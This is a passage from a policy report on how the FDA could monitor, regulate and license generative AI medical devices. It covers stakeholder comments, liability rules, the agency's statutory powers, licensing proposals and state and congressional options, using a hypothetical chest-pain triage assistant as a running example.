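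According to RAPS, the advisers' suggestions for bringing this information together included internal reviews of chat transcripts, error reports to the manufacturer, and a central database that sorts errors by severity. The database would help most with errors that seem isolated at one hospital but recur across many.

### The 2025 request for comments

The FDA asked about monitoring almost a year before it published the discussion paper. On 30 September 2025, it opened docket FDA-2025-N-4203 to ask how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to Crowell & Moring, the topics included performance metrics, data sources, what should trigger a reassessment, how people interact with the AI, and patient privacy. Comments were due by 1 December 2025. MedTech Dive counted more than 100 and found that patients, medical groups and device companies wanted different things.

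Patients wanted monitoring to be visible to them and to measure what they experience. Andrea Downing, who runs a patient rights group called the Light Collective, wrote that patients experience an AI error as extra visits and tests, confusion about a changed care plan, or distress when the software contradicts what they know about their own bodies. She said traditional metrics rarely measure these burdens. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted makers to test devices on diverse populations and patients to learn when AI contributes to their care and when a model changes.

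Needless hospital trips caused by the chest-pain assistant are one such burden. They involve no reportable injury or obvious malfunction, so the maker may never count them unless it asks patients.

Hospitals and medical groups agreed that AI devices need monitoring, but wanted manufacturers to do it. The American College of Surgeons said vendors should be responsible, not surgeons or other clinicians. The American Hospital Association (AHA), which has nearly 5,000 member organizations, said hospitals can't easily find flaws in a "black box" system and some lack the staff to try. The AHA asked for vendor standards with performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. It also wanted adverse event reports to record whether the algorithm had become unstable and whether the patients differed from those in the device's training data.

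In return, the AHA suggested letting a maker with a detailed monitoring plan and additional special controls get several uses cleared with fewer 510(k) applications. This could save hospitals money, since vendors often pass the application fees on to them, according to the AHA. Hospitals therefore support a version of the trade between premarket and postmarket evidence, provided that others do most of the postmarket work.

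The AHA asked the FDA to clarify that monitoring standards would not apply to decision support tools that fall outside the definition of a device. The law supports this, and the AHA argues that a tool built for six months' use can't justify a long monitoring program. But the request could leave the AHA's member hospitals with more work, because if the vendor of such a tool has no duty to monitor it, the hospital has to do so itself or rely on the vendor to do it voluntarily.

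Device companies opposed new universal duties. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association joined AdvaMed in asking for a risk-based approach, with special monitoring only in special circumstances. It argued that locked models, which don't change on their own, may carry less risk and may not need postmarket monitoring, while models that keep learning might need it. Olympus also wanted the FDA to rely on existing quality systems, and Masimo supported basing requirements on risk.

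Generative devices can drift even if the model stays the same, so the distinction between locked and learning models is a poor guide for them. Knowing whether the model learns helps in deciding how to monitor a device, but a locked model is not a reason to skip monitoring.

The AHA and the companies both wanted requirements that rise with risk, build on existing rules and don't consume too many resources. They mainly disagreed about whether the FDA needs to add monitoring duties for manufacturers or can rely on the quality systems manufacturers already have.

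### The comments of October 2026

Provider groups repeated their position when the FDA asked about generative devices. Vaidya reports that they lobbied the agency to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance. The American Hospital Association sent its recommendations on 19 October, the last day for comments (*AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

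Telehealth providers also want manufacturers to be accountable. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) describes the comments of the American Telemedicine Association's advocacy affiliate. The group favors comparing a device with the care patients would realistically get without it, which is one of the comparisons the FDA suggested. In rural and low-income areas, patients may get no care at all without the device.

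Hospitals in those areas are also likely to have the fewest people to check a device's output. If the FDA accepts more risk there because the alternative is worse, it has more reason to require the maker to do the monitoring.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include health systems, wants clinician oversight to be central to the design of the rules. Provider groups could easily agree with that, but the Chamber also proposes counting human review in a device's risk rating. This could shift work to providers, because the maker would get a lower risk rating for a check that a clinician has to perform.

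Suppose a tool drafts 60 replies to patients each day, and a doctor needs two minutes to check each one properly. The maker's safety argument then depends on two hours of a doctor's time a day. If the doctor has only 20 minutes, each draft gets 20 seconds. The maker can truthfully say that a doctor reviews every reply, but the review will catch far fewer errors than it did in testing. A maker that counts on human review should have to test it at a realistic workload and tell hospitals how much time it takes.

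Technology companies are less specific about who should do what. The CTA told the FDA in an earlier letter that there are few established protocols for deciding who should monitor generative tools after deployment, or how. It wanted the agency, developers and healthcare organizations to develop these protocols together, and warned against burdensome mandates. Together they could write useful protocols, but if these were voluntary, a model developer could still decline to disclose its updates.

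Some developers want the FDA to take the lead. Sharif Vakili, the chief executive of UpDoc, told MedTech Dive that without the agency's leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules, or bad actors and the reactions they provoke. In the same article, Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, said the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". Such reliance would give provider groups much of what they want, but it would give patients less unless the companies also had to publish what they found.

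### What hospitals can manage

Provider groups are right that many hospitals can't evaluate these devices alone. The best national figures come from *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed a 2023 survey. In that survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias. So only about 40% of all hospitals had checked a model's accuracy on their own data. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to have done so.

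The survey is three years old, and hospitals may have hired more people to do this work since then. But the survey covered models that mostly produce a score, such as a patient's risk of readmission, which a hospital can compare with what happened to the patient. Free-text advice takes much more work to check, so the figures probably overstate how many hospitals could evaluate a generative device.

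Hospitals differ widely in how well they can oversee AI tools. Kellie Owens, the NYU ethicist, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centers such as hers scrutinize the tools closely. The AHA says that many rural and safety net hospitals have not deployed any, because they lack the staff or money to govern and monitor them. It wants federal agencies to consider training, technical assistance and grants. Money would help, but small hospitals also see too few patients, a problem that extra staff can't solve.

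Suppose a small hospital's patients have 500 chats a month with the chest-pain assistant, and ten of those chats (2%) are emergencies. If the assistant starts to miss 3% of emergencies instead of 1%, the hospital can expect between three and four misses a year instead of about one. Even if staff found every miss and took four in a year as a sign of a problem, they would have only about an even chance of noticing the change within the year. A maker that pooled data from 200 such hospitals would expect about 60 misses in the first month instead of 20, and would notice at once.

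Pooling can also hide a local problem. If one hospital edits a document badly and the assistant there misses three of its ten emergencies in a month, the maker's total misses rise from about 20 to 23, which looks like chance. Staff at that hospital, who know about the edit, might notice that three heart attack patients had all been told to stay home.

The maker should therefore be responsible for measuring error rates, and each hospital for reporting what only it can know, such as a closed clinic, a changed document or a patient who came to harm. Owens similarly thinks vendors must supply products that keep working, which in her experience is "not always happening", while hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. Even a small hospital could manage a short list of duties, especially if the maker gave it a named contact and a simple form.

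The FDA is poorly placed to do the monitoring itself. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, notes that the agency has acknowledged it lacks the resources to significantly expand its surveillance of marketed devices. Another option is an independent body. RAPS describes a proposal for either the FDA or a public-private national board to certify clinical generative AI, with the power to withdraw certification later. A board could judge makers' results more neutrally than the makers do, but it would still depend on makers and hospitals for data.

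### Who is liable when a patient is harmed

The FDA doesn't regulate how doctors practice, and making manufacturers responsible for monitoring wouldn't by itself protect doctors from lawsuits. US courts generally judge malpractice by whether the clinician gave the care that a reasonably competent clinician would have given in the same situation. Courts have decided few cases about AI, so lawyers mostly reason from older rules. The table shows how those rules would probably apply to a doctor whose patient is harmed.

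| The device recommends | The doctor | The doctor's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows the advice | Usually safe, even if the advice was wrong for this patient |
| Standard care | Overrides it and does something unusual | At risk, especially if the device was right |
| Unusual care | Follows the advice | At risk if the advice was wrong |
| Unusual care | Overrides it and gives standard care | Usually safe, even if the device was right |

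Doctors are safest from liability if they give standard care whatever the device recommends. This protects patients from strange advice, but it also discourages doctors from following a device when its advice is better than usual practice. That could change as AI becomes common. If most doctors use a tool that catches drug interactions, a court might decide that a competent doctor would have used it too. Doctors could then face claims both for trusting AI and for ignoring it. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) calls this a "no-win" scenario, in which physicians answer for decisions they may not fully understand.

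Doctors have had similar worries about discrimination law. Law360 reported in 2024 that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association (AMA), objected to a new federal rule on discrimination in healthcare. He said "solely the clinician" would be liable if an algorithm discriminated against a patient. That overstated clinicians' share of the liability, since the rule also covered hospitals and insurers that receive federal money. But he was right that the rule was aimed at those who use an algorithm, not the company that built it.

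A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own carelessness in choosing equipment or training staff. If a hospital offered the chest-pain assistant to children when the maker had tested it only on adults, the maker's duty to monitor would be a weak defense for the hospital.

Makers can face claims that a product was defective or lacked a proper warning. Two older doctrines may limit these claims. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and when a patient gets a device through a doctor, the maker usually has to warn only the doctor. The second doctrine would be hard to apply to the chest-pain assistant, because no doctor is involved. Raine v. OpenAI, a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT's output contributed to a user's death, is similar. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* says that dispute is about the product because there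 is no physician to blame.

A maker's liability also depends on how its device reached the market. The Supreme Court has held that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims, but that 510(k) clearance generally does not. Makers of cleared devices therefore have less protection from lawsuits than makers of approved ones, although cleared devices usually pose less risk.

The liability of foundation model developers is the least settled. The supplier of a sound general-purpose component is usually not liable for what another company builds with it. A developer could argue that its model is such a component. The argument would be weaker if the developer had promoted the model for medical use or helped adapt it, and weaker still if an unannounced update had caused the error.

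The AMA's policy since 2019 has been that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. For now, much depends on contracts, in which a maker can ask a hospital to cover the cost of any lawsuit. A small hospital may have little power to refuse. Whoever pays, a court would need to know which version of the model ran, which documents it retrieved, what appeared on the screen and what the clinician did next. The maker and the hospital should decide before launch who will keep each of those records, because a later update may make it impossible to reproduce the model's answer.

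## What the FDA can require under present law

Provider groups want makers to monitor their devices, but the FDA can impose that duty only through powers Congress has given it. Lenz thinks the discussion paper's ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes, while its ideas for controls after sale may need new legislation. She is right about the testing, but the FDA can already order a good deal of monitoring after sale. It has much less power to act quickly on the results.

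The table lists the main powers under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

| Power | What it could require | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Special controls | Named tests, pass marks and monitoring for a type of class II device | Changing them for an existing type takes a public process |
| PMA conditions | Continued evaluation and regular reports on one device | Class III devices only |
| Section 522 order | Surveillance, ordered at authorization or later | Only some devices, and normally for no more than three years |
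| Quality system rule | Documented testing, complaint handling and control of suppliers | Binds the device maker, not the model's developer |
| PCCP | Performance limits and notices for planned changes | The maker has to propose the plan |
| Recall order | An end to distribution and use | Requires a reasonable probability of death or serious harm |

### Benchmarks and clinical evidence

The FDA has the most power before a device goes on sale, because it can refuse authorization. When it grants a De Novo request, it can include a benchmark and a passing score in the special controls for that type of device. It can require clinical trials for a PMA. It can also ask for clinical data in a 510(k) if the maker needs them to show that a new technology is as safe and effective as the predicate's.

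In a 510(k) review, the FDA may request only information relevant to whether the new device is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one, and it must choose the least burdensome way to settle that question. Suppose a maker adds a chat function to a cleared questionnaire. The FDA could justify tests of how the chat handles reworded answers and long conversations, because the chat function creates the risk of errors in both. It would have more trouble justifying a test of general medical knowledge if the chat only collects answers to fixed questions.

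Requiring an exam for all generative devices would be even harder. The FDA would have to issue a mandatory performance standard through formal rulemaking, or write the exam into the special controls for one device type after another. It could recommend the exam in guidance much sooner, but a maker could then offer other evidence instead.

### Monitoring after sale

Congress named postmarket surveillance as one of the special controls the FDA may use. The agency could therefore require the maker of the chest-pain assistant to have clinicians review 300 emergency chats a month. But the requirement would apply only to devices of the same type, so a product that reached the market under an older classification, as UpDoc did, would not be covered unless the FDA changed that classification too.

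Section 522 lets the FDA order surveillance of an individual device, even years after clearance. The device must be in class II or III and meet one of four conditions, such as being likely to cause serious harm if it fails or being expected to have significant use in children. The chest-pain assistant would qualify because a missed heart attack can kill, but a tool that advises on poison ivy probably would not.

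The surveillance timetable suits implants better than software. A maker has up to 15 months after the order to begin surveillance, and the FDA can normally require no more than 36 months of it unless the maker agrees to more. If each foundation model stays available for about a year, the assistant could be on its second model before surveillance starts and its fifth by the time surveillance ends.

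The quality system rule covers most device makers, including those with older clearances. Since February 2026 it has incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for devices, which requires makers to gather feedback on their devices in use. FDA inspectors can check whether a maker follows its own monitoring procedures. But the rule is poorly suited to setting a maximum miss rate, because Congress excluded evaluations of safety and effectiveness from the design testing it covers. Without an act of Congress, the FDA could amend the rule to require regular retesting even when the maker has changed nothing, which would close the gap Lenz identified.

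The existing frameworks that device companies defended in 2025 allow the FDA to require more than the companies may want. For example, the FDA could use its own regulations to make the changes to adverse event reports that the AHA requested.

The proposal to trade premarket evidence for monitoring also has some legal basis. Congress requires the FDA, when it reviews a PMA, to consider whether controls after sale can reduce the effectiveness data it needs. The provision doesn't mention safety, and the maker must still show reasonable assurance of effectiveness at the time of approval. The FDA could therefore accept a smaller study, but it couldn't approve the chest-pain assistant on a promise to establish its effectiveness later.

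### Withdrawing a device that misses its threshold

Suppose the assistant's special controls limit missed emergencies to 1%, and the maker's reviews find a rate of 3%. The FDA could argue that the assistant no longer meets the terms of its class and is being sold unlawfully. The clearance would not lapse automatically, so if the maker disagreed, the agency might have to ask a court for an injunction or a seizure.

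Taking back a 510(k) clearance is difficult. In 2008 the FDA cleared Menaflex, an implant for damaged knees, but later decided the clearance was a mistake and rescinded it. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency should have used the slower procedure for reclassifying devices, which gives the public notice and a chance to comment. The FDA has clearer powers over PMA devices. It can withdraw an approval after offering a hearing, or suspend it temporarily if the device is likely to cause death or serious harm.

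The FDA can order a recall of any class of device, but the same high threshold applies. An assistant that missed three times as many heart attacks as its maker had promised would probably meet it, but one that needlessly sent 40% of its other patients to hospital instead of 20% probably would not, even if it broke an agreed limit.

The FDA could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring a built-in fallback. A special control could require the assistant to replace its chat with a list of warning signs and a telephone number whenever missed emergencies exceed the limit. The agency would then not need to revoke the authorization, although it would still depend on the maker to measure missed emergencies honestly. The FDA also has more freedom in the TEMPO pilot, where participants have no authorization to lose and the agency has only agreed not to enforce certain rules.

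### Information from foundation model developers

The Act's definition of a device includes components, so the FDA could try to treat a foundation model inside a device as a component. But its regulations exempt component suppliers from registration and from the quality system rule. A developer could also object that it built the model for general use, though that objection would be weaker if it sold a special version to device makers.

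The FDA therefore has to work mainly through the device maker. Where applicable, ISO 13485 calls for a written agreement that a supplier will notify the device maker of relevant changes before making them. Inspectors can ask the assistant's maker for that agreement, and reviewers can refuse to authorize a device if the maker can't explain how it will detect a new model. This puts pressure on developers only if they want device makers as customers. If a developer refuses to disclose its training data, the FDA can reject the device but probably can't compel the developer to disclose it.

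A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) doesn't solve this problem either, because it covers changes the maker planned, and an unannounced model update isn't one of them. Congress let the FDA require performance limits for changes made under a plan, and notification if the device stops working as intended.

### The precertification pilot

The FDA has tried before to pair lighter review with more monitoring. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily, for a software precertification pilot. *Translation of Medical AR Research into Clinical Practice* describes the program as a voluntary model for assessing software without delaying patients' access to it. The FDA would first assess a company's culture and its record in areas such as product quality and patient safety. A company that did well would get a shorter review for its products, or no review for those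 with the lowest risk, and would share data on how they performed in use.

Three Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, asked in 2018 what legal authority the FDA had for its software precertification pilot. The FDA responded by testing the idea within the De Novo route. It couldn't reserve a new device type for companies it had appraised, because other companies could cite the first device as a predicate. It also couldn't require participants to supply more information than existing law demanded, and companies offered few suitable products.

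In its final report of September 2022, the FDA concluded that fast-changing technologies could benefit from a new regulatory approach, which would require a change in the law. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* notes that precertification never became a general route to market. It adds that the European Union does something similar for devices of intermediate risk. Assessors examine one representative device in detail and certify the company's quality system, and the company can then assess its other devices itself.

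The pilot gives little reason to reject benchmarking, because the discussion paper would have the FDA judge each finished product rather than the company. It gives more reason to worry about monitoring, because a company that promised data in return for a lighter review may stop sending them, and the FDA would then need legal authority to require them.

Device makers had no reason to object to predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) before Congress wrote them into law, because the plans spared them later applications. The FDA can often relax a requirement by agreement, but it needs clearer authority to impose a new one. Courts have also become less willing to accept agencies' claims of authority since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

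### Competency and the practice of medicine

States license and discipline doctors, while the FDA regulates products. The Act bars the agency from interfering with a practitioner's authority to prescribe or use a legally marketed device for any condition. Some members of the FDA's advisory panel raised this boundary in 2024, questioning whether the agency should get involved at all with accountability for generative devices, according to RAPS. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo thought local governance mattered more than national "because value sets are often local".

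In 2020 the FDA banned electric shock devices used to treat self-injury but left similar devices legal for other purposes. An appeals court struck down the ban in 2021 because it interfered with medical practice, and Congress had to change the law to let the FDA ban devices for particular uses.

The FDA already authorizes some devices that can perform a doctor's duties, the kind that concern the legal experts in Law360's report. In 2018 it granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a specialist to interpret them. Testing whether the chest-pain assistant recognizes a heart attack likewise evaluates a product, whatever the FDA calls the test.

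The worry is stronger if the FDA starts to decide how a clinic must supervise the software. The agency can limit a device to use under a licensed practitioner and set other conditions if safety requires them. But a rule requiring a doctor to review every tenth chat would look much like regulation of the doctor. McGuireWoods expects state law on medical practice to keep clinical AI in a supporting role, even if the FDA authorizes more of it.

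### Proposals to license clinical AI

Some scholars would go further and license AI much as states license clinicians. According to Innolitics, the discussion paper cites three articles on the subject. The FDA cites two recent studies for the view that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device frameworks.

In a 2026 article, Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal proposed a plan for overseeing generative AI health tools, which Craven (2026) describes in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*. Patel works on regulation at Google and previously led the FDA's digital health work, including the precertification pilot. Under the plan, an AI tool would take certification exams, work under expert clinicians in something like a residency, and undergo retraining and recertification. They call this "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism".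 They suggest a body that could decertify tools, but it would have little effect unless hospitals, insurers or the law required certification.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose a more detailed system for AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Hodges (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, reproduces their opening argument that the shortage of doctors makes such systems urgent. Bergman explained the steps in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania:

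1. The AI scores at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams.
2. It treats a set number of patients in a clinic while human clinicians review its cases.
3. It receives a license for defined tasks in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone.
4. It renews the license every year or two and remains under monitoring.

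A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the Department of Health and Human Services would run the system and charge developers fees. Bergman wants Congress to create it and make its certificates binding on the states.

The third article, by Oscar Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025), is about AI agents, which do not fit well under rules written for products with a fixed task.

Eric Bressman and two colleagues made a similar proposal in 2025 for a federal digital licensing board, according to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* They compare today's worries about AI with those of the late 19th century, when quack remedies and uneven training led states to license doctors. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and say licensing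 could replace or complement FDA clearance. Replacing clearance would also mean finding a substitute for the FDA's recall powers.

The exam is the weakest step because most current models would pass it and, as the Oxford trial showed, it is a poor measure of how they do with real patients.

Supervised practice is a much better test, but a license for one clinic may be based on very few serious cases. A small clinic with 500 chats a month, 2% of them emergencies, would need about 30 months to see the 299 emergencies needed to support a miss rate below 1%, and its license would come up for renewal before then. Pooling results from many clinics would help, though the license would then reflect the product more than the setting.

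Licensing also deters misconduct by doctors partly because losing a license ends a career. With software, the threat of losing a license deters the developer only through lost revenue, which fines and recalls can also cause.

Chevon Rariy, who sits on the FDA's advisory committee, welcomed Patel and Blumenthal's approach but told Craven that overworked clinicians can't audit every output. She also wanted validation outside academic medical centers, including in patients' homes. The American Medical Association objects to autonomy as a goal. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, the association holds that AI should support doctors' judgment, and its chief executive argues that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. Doctors have a financial interest in that view, but in the association's March survey, only 17% of the physicians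 who used AI used it to assist with diagnoses.

### States that let AI treat patients

Some states are acting before a federal system is in place. Utah allows AI to prescribe some drugs, according to Penn LDI. In a pilot the state announced in January 2026, software from the company Doctronic can renew existing prescriptions for a list of common medicines, and doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Even if those 250 contained no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, which may be tolerable for a skin cream but not for a blood thinner.

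In 2025, Illinois barred AI from conducting therapy with clients, even under a licensed therapist's supervision. If the FDA authorized an AI voice therapist like Limbic's, the maker might argue that federal device law overrides the ban, since states generally can't add their own safety requirements to specific federal ones. Illinois could reply that its law regulates therapy rather than devices.

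Two conservative policy groups have written model bills for other states. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would create a new kind of healthcare provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", and distinguish its services from commercial medical devices. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) asserts state sovereignty over medical practice and says that rules must not protect the economic interests of human providers. It sorts AI by its role (from informational to autonomous) and by the patient's condition (from preventive to critical), much like the FDA's risk grid.

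A state can decide who may practice medicine, but it can't take software out of the federal definition of a device by calling it a provider. A company with a state provider license might still need FDA authorization. Bergman advises states not to certify clinical competence and to concentrate on matters such as supervision and scope of practice. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* likewise favors federal regulation of AI products. It proposes a new, voluntary FDA route for autonomous software, under which the developer would be responsible for monitoring the product after sale.

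### What Congress could change

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 is the bill that addresses these questions most directly. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) explains that it would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off. The software would need both state permission and FDA authorization. The bill sets no standard for how well the software must prescribe, and it will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

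As Bergman points out, only Congress can override state law to settle the division of power between the states and the FDA. A president can't do so by executive order. Bressman expects the patchwork of state rules to grow as long as Congress and the FDA do nothing.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to stay within its current authority. In its letter, the Chamber asks the agency to confirm that a software function isn't a device just because it uses generative AI or is used in a clinical setting. That is already the law, but confirming it would reassure companies that build administrative tools.

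The FDA's power to collect fees from device makers expires at the end of September 2027, and the bill to renew it is the next good opportunity for legislation. Congress has often used such bills to amend device law. A national licensing office would be a large addition. Congress could do more for the ideas in the discussion paper with two narrower changes. It could let the FDA grant clearances that are suspended automatically when a device misses an agreed threshold, and it could require developers that supply device makers to give notice before they change a model.
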